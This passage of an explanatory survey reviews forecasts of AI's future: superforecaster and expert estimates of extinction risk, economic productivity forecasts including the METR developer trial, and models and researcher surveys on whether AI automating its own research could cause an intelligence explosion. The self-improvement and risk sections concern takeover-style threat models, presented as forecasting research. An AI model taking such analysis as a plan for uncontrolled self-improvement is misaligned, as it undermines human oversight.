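The institute found no link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk. When it divided participants into four groups by accuracy, the most accurate quarter was not consistently more or less worried than the others. This is the most direct evidence against using the 2025 scores to choose between 3% and 0.38%. It isn't decisive, because 38 questions give only a rough measure of each person's skill, and a modest link could easily have gone unnoticed.

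The mistakes about AI might still matter more than the average score. AI's progress surprised superforecasters more than it surprised experts, and superforecasters' estimates of risk depended partly on how soon they expected powerful AI. A survey after the tournament defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. When asked to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, superforecasters raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from about 0.2% to 1%. If progress since 2022 makes an early date more likely, the superforecasters should, by their own reasoning, be more worried than they were.

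But this would not bring them to the experts' level, because the experts' median rose from 2% to 6% under the same assumption. The 2023 follow-up supports this, since both sides expected very capable AI by 2100 but disagreed about whether it would develop dangerous goals, whether society would respond well and how hard it would be to kill everyone. Forecasting a mathematics score well is little help in answering these questions. The four AI results are also not independent evidence, because advances in language models contributed to all of them.

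In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) also considers even excellent forecasters an imperfect fit for long-term questions. One reason to give their record some weight is that the alternative is usually to trust people with no record. The scores so far justify expecting faster AI progress than superforecasters did in 2022, but they provide very little evidence about how dangerous that progress will be.

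More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

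## Forecasts of productivity and economic growth, 2023 to 2026

Economists need further assumptions to turn estimates of what AI can do into forecasts of economic growth. Many divide jobs into tasks, estimate what share of the tasks AI could do and how much that would save, and then assume how quickly firms will adopt it. Two well-known forecasts made this way, from 2023 and 2024, put the gain in productivity at 9.2% and 0.53%.

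Both figures are for total factor productivity (TFP), which is output beyond what added labour and capital account for. Labour productivity, by contrast, is output per hour of work. If a workshop buys a second machine for every worker, its labour productivity will probably rise, but its TFP will rise only if it produces more with the same workers and machines.

### Goldman Sachs's estimate

Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* in March 2023. They used O*NET, a database of tasks in more than 900 American occupations. They judged that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, could take over 13 of the database's 39 kinds of work activity, up to a difficulty of 4 on a seven-point scale. Under that limit, AI could work out the interest cost of financing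 a new building but could not analyse the cost of medical care at every American hospital. They also assumed that AI could not automate jobs done mainly outdoors or by physical labour.

On these assumptions, AI could do a quarter of all work tasks in the United States, including 46% of those in office administration, 44% in law and 6% in construction. About 7% of workers would lose their jobs to AI, and most of them would find new ones that were only slightly less productive. Many more would keep their jobs and get more done. Together these effects would add about 1.5 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth for ten years, roughly doubling its recent pace, and would eventually raise the world's annual output by 7%.

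The ten years would begin only once about half of businesses had adopted the technology. Electric motors and personal computers each took about 20 years to reach that level, and productivity growth then rose by about 1.5 points in both cases. Hatzius and colleagues therefore gave no starting date and left the boost out of the bank's regular growth forecasts. They estimated that the boost would range from 0.3 points a year if AI could do only easy tasks, such as skimming a short article for its main point, to 2.9 points if it could do difficult ones. Spreading the same gains over 30 years instead of ten would cut the annual boost by two-thirds.

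### Acemoglu's calculation

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu reached a much lower figure in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He used a version of Hulten's theorem, under which a modest cost saving in one part of the economy raises total factor productivity (TFP) by the saving multiplied by that part's share of the economy. For example, if AI makes tasks worth 10% of the economy 20% cheaper, TFP rises by 2%.

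Nathan and Grimberg (2024), in *Gen AI*, a Goldman Sachs report on whether AI spending would pay off, printed an interview in which Acemoglu explained his inputs:

1. AI could affect 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their value.
2. Only 23% of those would be worth automating within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. On those tasks, AI saves 27% of labour costs. This is the average from two experiments, one on writing and one on customer service.
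4. Labour is only part of what a task costs. Acemoglu's result implies a share of about 53%.

The gain in TFP over ten years is then

0.046 × 0.27 × 0.53 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%

Acemoglu lowered this estimate to 0.53% because some tasks are harder for AI to learn than those in the experiments. GDP would rise by about 0.9%, more than productivity, because firms would also invest in new equipment. He left out a third experiment, in which AI saved programmers 56% of their time, because he thought their task was unusually simple.

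### Why the two estimates differ

In the same report, Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs compared his estimate with Acemoglu's. Acemoglu assumed that AI would automate 4.6% of tasks, and Goldman assumed 25%. Goldman also included displaced workers' output in new occupations and other workers' gains from new kinds of task, and Acemoglu left out both. Briggs found that these two differences explained more than 80% of the gap between Acemoglu's 0.53% and Goldman's 9.2%.

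In Acemoglu's formula, including the third experiment would raise the cost saving to 36% and the gain in TFP to about 0.9%. Raising the share of tasks to 25% would increase the gain to about 3.6%. The share of tasks therefore matters far more, but no plausible value for it would bring the result to 9.2%. Most of the remaining difference comes from new work. Briggs pointed out that 60% of American workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu agreed that earlier technologies had created new occupations, but said this was "not a law of nature", since it depends on which technologies companies choose to build.

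The disagreement about tasks is partly about timing. Goldman's 25% describes the economy after full adoption, while Acemoglu's 4.6% is what he expected within ten years. Briggs accepted that much automation might not be cost-effective in that time, and Acemoglu thought the two forecasts differed more about when AI would matter than about its ultimate promise. Goldman's forecast for actual growth was therefore more modest than its headline figure. Goldman Sachs' *AI May Start to Boost US GDP in 2027* forecasts that AI will begin to have a measurable effect in 2027 and will add 0.4 percentage points to annual growth by 2034. According to Briggs, that would still leave GDP 6.1% higher in 2034 than without AI, nearly seven times the increase Acemoglu forecast.

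Two of Acemoglu's inputs now look low. The 19.9% comes from a study of what models could do around the time of GPT-4, and AI has improved a great deal since. The 23% comes from research by the MIT economist Neil Thompson and colleagues on computer vision, where a firm may need a system designed for a single job. A general-purpose language model costs much less to try, since a firm can buy subscriptions for its staff. Thompson still expects adoption to lag far behind what AI can do. In Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Impact the Labor Market*, a podcast recorded in June 2026, he gives the example of a doctor's office, where AI can do little useful work until someone gives it access to private medical records.

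Acemoglu's and Briggs's forecasts had not moved much closer by then. Briggs still expected AI to raise labour productivity by 15% after full adoption, and thought about 9% of American workers would have to change jobs over ten years. Acemoglu expected net job losses of less than 2–4% within five years, and larger ones later if companies kept designing AI to replace workers rather than help them.

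The share of tasks that AI can do is a poor predictor of how many jobs it will remove. Thompson explains that the effect on employment and pay depends on which part of a job is automated. Satellite navigation took over the most skilled part of taxi driving, so many more people could do the work and pay fell. Spell-checkers took over the least skilled part of proofreading, so the number of proofreaders fell and their pay rose.

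### METR's trial with software developers

Any such forecast needs a figure for how much time AI saves, and people are bad at guessing it. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one.

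| | Change in time per task when using AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

All three groups expected a large speed-up, but AI slowed the developers down. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%, and the result applies to a particular kind of work. These developers already knew their code in detail and had high standards, so they had less to gain from AI than a newcomer would and spent time correcting what it wrote. Even after finishing the work, they thought AI had saved them time. This gap between the last two rows of the table is more important for economists than the slowdown itself, because it is a reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how many hours AI saves them.

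METR began a second round in August 2025 with newer tools. In results published in February 2026, developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited developers took 4% less, although neither result ruled out a small slowdown. METR thought these figures probably understated the time saved. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part for the same reason, so the trial lost the work on which AI helped most. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but that the new data were weak evidence of how much, and it began redesigning the experiment.

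### Slow diffusion and fast adoption

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, gave the fullest argument that AI's economic effect will be slow. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish inventing a method from developing useful products, and both from the slower process by which organisations change how they work. Factories gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came after owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors and trained people to work in them. Better motors would not have sped up this process much, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the same is true of better AI models.

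People have started using AI much faster than they started using electricity. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) found that 54.6% of American adults under 65 used generative AI less than three years after ChatGPT appeared, up ten percentage points in a year. Personal computer use had reached only about 20% three years after the first mass-market model. But Bick and colleagues found in an earlier paper that use of generative AI at work had grown only about as fast as use of the personal computer had.

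Narayanan and Kapoor reply that counting users is misleading, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as much as someone who uses it all day. Computers were also expensive, while a chatbot can be free. Recent figures support them on this point. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but at least half do in only 40%.

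Another objection is to the comparison with electricity itself. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that AI's gradual early effects do not show that it is like earlier technologies, since a technology that later proves very different could also start slowly. For example, AI might help firms with the reorganisation that adopting it requires, whereas electric motors could not help redesign a factory. No one has yet measured whether this help shortens the delay.

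Even shallow use of AI could raise productivity by as much as Acemoglu forecast. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (February 2025), Bick and colleagues reported that workers who used generative AI said it had saved them 5.4% of their hours in the previous week. They calculated that this would make the whole workforce 1.1% more productive. Multiplying 1.1% by the 53% labour share gives a gain in TFP of about 0.6%, slightly more than the 0.53% that Acemoglu forecast for a decade. But the hours saved are workers' own estimates, which METR's trial gives good reason to doubt, and workers who finish early don't necessarily produce more.

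### What economists and other forecasters expect

Goldman's and Acemoglu's figures each come from one model. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked a large group for numerical forecasts. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the 4,866 experts invited finished it, although the researchers paid experts $100 an hour. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited. The researchers gave extra weight to under-represented kinds of economist to correct for this, which changed the results little.

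On average, economists gave the slow scenario for AI's abilities in 2030 a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters were slightly more sceptical, with 45% on slow progress and 13% on rapid progress, and the public gave rapid progress 18%. These are the economists' median forecasts for the economy, overall and under each scenario:

| | Overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
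|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Labour productivity growth, 2030 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Labour productivity growth, 2050 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Workers' share of output, 2030 | 54.3% | 55.0% | 54.0% | 52.0% |
| Workers' share of output, 2050 | 50.0% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |

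Economists gave a 61% chance of at least moderate progress but expected growth of 2.5% a year, barely above the 2.4% average of the previous five years. Their most common explanation was that new technologies take decades to spread, which is also Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation. They also mentioned ageing populations, falling immigration, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Some of these factors would slow growth even without AI, so economists could forecast steady growth and still expect AI to contribute substantially. Eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues looked at were lower, at around 2% for the same years.

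Over the longer term the groups differ more, especially under the rapid scenario:

| Median forecast for about 2050 | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| GDP growth, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| TFP growth, overall | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| TFP growth, rapid scenario | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
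| Labour force participation, overall | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Labour force participation, rapid scenario | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

Economists expected TFP growth to rise from about 1% a year to 1.2% by 2030, an increase of about 0.2 points. Acemoglu's estimate amounts to less than 0.1 points a year over a decade, and Goldman's to about 0.9. On this rough comparison, the typical economist was closer to Acemoglu, at least for the next few years, though some of the increase they expected may not come from AI.

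If growth followed the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario, the American economy in 2050 would be about 25% larger than under their overall forecast. Annual growth by then would be close to the 4% average of 1951 to 1973. No group's median was close to the 30% a year that some economists think possible if AI automates research. But economists were very unsure about the rapid scenario. Their median range for annual growth around 2050 was 1% to 7%, with a 10% chance of growth below that range and a 10% chance of growth above it.

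### Jobs, wealth and policy

Economists forecast a much larger change in labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, than in the unemployment rate, which counts only those looking for work. Participation was 62.6% at the start of 2025. Economists expected it to fall to 59.2% by 2050 under slow AI progress and to 55.0% under rapid progress. The difference of 4.2 points, applied to about 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, comes to 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs. They caution that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways too.

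If AI progress was rapid, the economists' combined forecasts put the chance that labour force participation would be below 45% in 2050, far lower than at any time in the survey's historical data, at about one in seven. They expected blue-collar jobs to shrink most, to 8% of the labour force, because the rapid scenario includes capable robots. White-collar jobs would stop growing as a share of the total, and care and service jobs would rise to 57%.

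Economists expected the gains to go disproportionately to people who are already rich. The wealthiest tenth of households owned 71% of American wealth in 2023. The economists' median forecast for this share in 2050 was 75% overall and 80% under rapid progress, a level last seen in the late 1930s. They expected the typical household's income, after inflation, to be about $100,000 under rapid progress and $92,000 under slow progress.

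Economists and the public made similar forecasts for growth and labour force participation but disagreed more about policy. Economists most often supported retraining for displaced workers, at 72%. Only 14% of them wanted the government to guarantee everyone a job, compared with 57% of the public.

### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about the economy

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this with their scenarios and reached the opposite conclusion. They pooled the economists' forecasts and split the variance, a measure of how spread out the forecasts are, into four parts. For GDP growth in 2030 the shares were:

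| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the variation comes from individual economists being very unsure of their own forecasts, rather than from disagreement between them. Nearly all of the disagreement is about how AI of a given ability would affect the economy. The same was true for employment and inequality, and this kind of disagreement accounted for 40% of the total variation in forecasts of labour force participation in 2050.

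Differences in beliefs about the speed of AI progress have little effect on overall growth forecasts, as a rough calculation shows. A quarter of economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Moving that difference of about 13 percentage points from the moderate scenario to the rapid one, where growth is 0.7 points higher, raises the overall growth forecast by only about 0.1 points. By contrast, the middle half of economists' forecasts for growth under rapid progress ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range of 1.6 points.

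The 0.3% makes the result look stronger than it is. Karger and colleagues combined the slow and moderate scenarios for this analysis, so if one economist expected slow progress and another moderate, their disagreement about AI counted as disagreement about the economy. Economists differed widely on this point, and the middle half of their probabilities for slow progress ranged from 17% to 60%. Two people could also both accept the rapid scenario while one imagined AI that barely met its description and the other AI far beyond it. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this second problem but think it had a limited effect, because the written explanations suggested that most people understood the scenarios in similar ways.

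Cunningham was also writing about a wider range of opinion, including people in the AI industry who expect far more than the rapid scenario describes. They may disagree with most economists mainly about AI's abilities, as he argues, even if economists disagree with one another mainly about its effects, as Karger and colleagues found. The survey also displayed historical growth rates prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to those rates. If economists do disagree mainly about AI's effects, better forecasts of its abilities would do little to narrow the differences between their growth forecasts, and evidence about how firms use AI would help more.

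### The share of work hours assisted by AI

LEAP's experts forecast the share of all work hours in which people use generative AI. Their median forecast for 2030 was 18%, up from a baseline of 4.1% measured in November 2024. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected only 10.1%, or 24.2% under rapid progress.

The figures come from a survey of American workers aged 18 to 64 that Bick and colleagues now run every quarter. The FRED Blog, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that the share of workers using AI, the share of hours it assists and the time it saves have all been rising. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI assisted 5.7% of hours at the end of 2025, whereas most LEAP forecasters had expected about 4%. TechInformed reports a figure of 5.2% for January and February 2026, also from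 economists at the St. Louis Fed. The lower figure may reflect chance variation between samples or a slightly different measure, so it doesn't establish that use fell.

Both readings are compatible with LEAP's forecast. If the share keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will reach about 26% at the end of 2030 on the 5.7% reading and about 14% on the 5.2% reading. If it instead rises by the same number of percentage points each year, it will fall well short of 18% on either reading and end up closer to the economists' 10.1%. A technology's use often grows quickly at first and then levels off, so the next two or three years of data should be more informative than the first.

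### Growth and productivity in 2026

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November. That is faster than economists expected even if AI progressed rapidly, but they were forecasting average growth over five years, and growth varies widely from quarter to quarter. Nathan and Grimberg noted that growth averaged 4.1% in the second half of 2023. It then slowed.

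Some of the growth in 2026 came from building AI. The news site Axios attributed the upward revision to business investment in AI as well as consumer spending. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if the models inside never make anyone more productive. TechInformed puts capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in 2025 at $412 billion, equivalent to 1.31% of American GDP. Part of this paid for imported equipment, which does not count towards GDP.

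Productivity is a better test, and it has not surged. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. That is close to the 2.0% economists forecast for 2030 under slow AI progress and well below their 3.2% forecast under rapid progress. However, the rapid scenario describes AI in 2030, and nearly everyone who expects AI to raise productivity also expects a delay.

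Evidence from the job market is also inconclusive. Karger and colleagues cite an American study in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. Researchers in Denmark found a similar decline, but it was not linked to whether firms had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. In June 2026 Briggs estimated that AI was reducing American job growth by 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month, with little effect on the wider economy.

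Acemoglu forecast that AI would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual productivity growth, far too little to detect among ordinary year-to-year changes. Goldman's forecast of 1.5 points would be easy to detect, but the bank did not expect a measurable effect on GDP before 2027 and made the full boost conditional on widespread adoption. Under both forecasts, productivity growth in 2026 would be ordinary.

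## Forecasts of AI systems that improve AI

Economists who think growth of 30% a year is possible expect it to come from AI that automates research, including research on AI itself. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left open whether each improvement would lead to the next quickly enough to cause one. Forecasters have since tried to answer this with growth models, data on past progress and surveys of experts. Most of the models' central estimates narrowly imply an explosion, but their ranges are wide enough to include the opposite result.

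### How the loop works

The most detailed account of the loop is by Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They concentrate on software, which for them includes training methods, data and the programs built around a model. New chips take years to design and manufacture, whereas a company can use better software on its existing chips almost at once. The loop has four steps:

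1. A company trains an AI system that can do all the work of its human AI researchers.
2. Training a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the same chips can then run a great many copies. Eth and Davidson estimate hundreds of thousands for a leading model of early 2025, and many millions within a few years.
3. The copies look for better software.
4. Better software lets the same chips run more copies, or more capable ones, which go back to step 3 as a larger workforce.

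Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each round takes more work than the last. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers instead, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Physical limits would end the process at some point, but nobody knows how far away they are.

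### The growth equation

Davidson and other modellers express the same idea in an equation borrowed from the economics of innovation:

growth rate of software = *c* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is the level of the software, *L* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The growth rate is a percentage, so at a constant rate *A* doubles at regular intervals. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is lower, the growth rate rises by less because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements become harder to find.

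While people do the research, companies have to keep hiring to make up for β. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, *L* rises in proportion to *A*, and the equation becomes

growth rate of software = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up only if λ is larger than β. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or 0.93, times as long as the last, which is about 7% less time. If λ is 0.35 and β is still 0.5, the factor is 2^0.15, or 1.11, and each doubling takes about 11% longer. If the first doubling takes six months, the fifth takes about four and a half months in the first case and nine in the second.

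An explosion in this mathematical sense can still be slow. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the software would have to double about 33 times, over nearly seven years, before its growth rate became ten times higher. By then it would be billions of times better, and it may well have reached a physical limit long before.

Modellers usually report the ratio λ/β, which they call *r*. It is roughly the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1, but *r* alone does not determine how sharply. In the example with slowing progress, *r* is 0.7. Eth and Davidson also consider an *r* of 0.7, but they ignore duplicated work, which amounts to setting λ to 1. They find that each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Progress could still be very fast before it fizzles. If the first doubling took one month, software would improve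 about thirtyfold in the first year.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does any research by comparing the growth of software with the growth of human effort. For example, Eth and Davidson cite a study in which the typical computer algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems. The number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an *r* of 4. They warn that this figure is very rough. Epoch AI made more careful estimates for particular fields:

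| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant of these fields, and its 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by Chan, Winter and 20 colleagues, reports Ho and Whitfill's central estimates as between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last excludes a fizzle.

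These intervals leave out some of the uncertainty, because both parts of the ratio are hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people publishing in a field, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. Existing estimates also use the efficiency of training a model, while the number of AI researchers that a company can run depends on the efficiency of running a model. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, and some software improvements work well only on very large models. If growing computing power made those improvements possible, the estimates are too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise *r*.

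### More copies and better researchers

The basic equation treats a model that costs half as much to run as equivalent to a more capable one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) calls this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency (how much research AI does per unit of computing power) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all).

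An explosion then requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit research output. Under one of the model's assumptions about how closely research tasks depend on each other, AI that could do half of the tasks would raise output to at most about six times what people could produce alone, even with unlimited computing power. At 90% of tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

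Tadepalli estimated *r* separately for capability and efficiency. The capability estimate, based partly on METR's time horizons, is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), and the efficiency estimate is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion requires both values to be above 1, which happened in 49% of the simulations.

The results depend mostly on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ about tenfold. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. The 49% is not a forecast, partly because the model leaves out the computing power researchers need for experiments.

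### Experiments need computing power

The main objection to a software-driven explosion is that a shortage of computing power for experiments would limit it. If a company replaced a thousand human researchers with a million AI ones and bought no more chips, each researcher would have at most a thousandth as much computing power for testing ideas. Progress would depend on whether more thinking could make up for having fewer experiments per researcher.

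Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace another. If the elasticity between thought and computing power is above 1, plentiful thought can make up for scarce experiments, and an explosion still needs only λ to exceed β. If it is below 1, the fixed supply of computing power caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then be possible only if improvements became easier to find as software got better. In that case human researchers could cause one without AI, which few people believe.

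Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The estimate was 2.58, high enough for an intelligence explosion.

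But the companies' largest models were growing too, and an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, counting how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model. The cost of each such experiment had risen faster than pay, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

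The same data thus support opposite conclusions, depending on which kind of experiment matters. The data are also weak, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power. They assumed that it was always a third of the amount used in training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

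Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This helps if useful experiments stay the same size, but not if researchers have to test ideas at close to the size of the largest models, because developers also use the efficiency gains to make those models larger.

They also point out that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. This is a stronger reply, but in Whitfill and Wu's model, extrapolating from small tests changes the conditions for an explosion only if AI researchers keep getting better at it. They could also find bugs before running an experiment, stop unpromising ones early, or work on methods that need little computing power, such as better prompts.

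Training time is another possible limit, since the most powerful models take months to train. Eth and Davidson think it would delay an explosion rather than prevent one. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, a company could cut its training runs to a third of their length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model.

Eth and Davidson's best guess for *r* was about 1 to 4 when they included improvements in capability and in work done after training. To allow for fixed hardware, they cut it to about 0.5 to 2. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds data and human labour to the possible bottlenecks. If AI can help with only some parts of research, each additional unit of computing power used to run AI researchers is worth less.

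### What AI researchers expect after human-level AI

AI Impacts has asked about an intelligence explosion since its first survey in 2016, giving each participant one of three questions. One of them presents an argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought there was about an even chance that this was broadly correct. Opinion was widely spread, as AI Impacts shows for the 299 people who answered in 2023:

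| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 24% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 23% |

Respondents who thought the argument was probably wrong outnumbered those who thought it was probably right by 47% to 29%.

The other two questions are about what would happen after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrived. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within 30 years. For AI becoming vastly better than people in every profession, the figures were 10% and 60%. The last figure was up from 50% in 2016, while the other medians were the same in all three rounds. Over the same period the expected date of HLMI moved 14 years earlier, but most respondents still thought a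 dramatic speed-up in the first two years after it was unlikely.

### The pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute

In a 2025 survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the probability that AI would progress as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

They measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power and software. The growth in effective compute between two models is how many times as much computing power the earlier model's developers would have needed to match the later model with the methods they had at the time. If the later model used twice the computing power and methods that were twice as efficient, effective compute rose fourfold.

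The median expert gave the event a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked for forecasts that assumed AI had reached certain abilities. When the assumption was that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended research projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. The gap nearly closed, which suggests that many superforecasters had doubted that AI would become so capable in time. The small change for experts is weak evidence that their views held steady, because a median of eight answers can stay the same while individuals change their minds.

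Results on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about a day, would have persuaded hardly anyone. Many participants already expected AI to beat people on it by 2027. Experts thought the threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

The groups disagreed far more about what such an acceleration would do to society. They gave probabilities for four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher forecasts when they assumed that AI progress became three or even ten times faster, but a gap remained. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters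 were divided on that, and many thought physical obstacles and human intervention would limit the effects even if AGI had arrived.

The experts were chosen for their technical research or their experience in forecasting AI. All of them had forecast AI trends before, and one had a doctorate in computer science. METR describes the results as only suggestive because participants' answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

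### Company researchers and academics

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, looked for the reasons behind such disagreements. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

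Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. They disagreed about how hard the remaining steps would be. Researchers at leading companies mostly thought steady improvements would be enough, while academics more often expected to need new ideas. Limits on computing power came up in 11 interviews and limits on data in five.

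Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what to research, and often expected the second to be harder for AI. Chan and colleagues cite a June 2025 study that already gave some reason to doubt this, in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work. However, choosing among ideas is easier than thinking of an original one.

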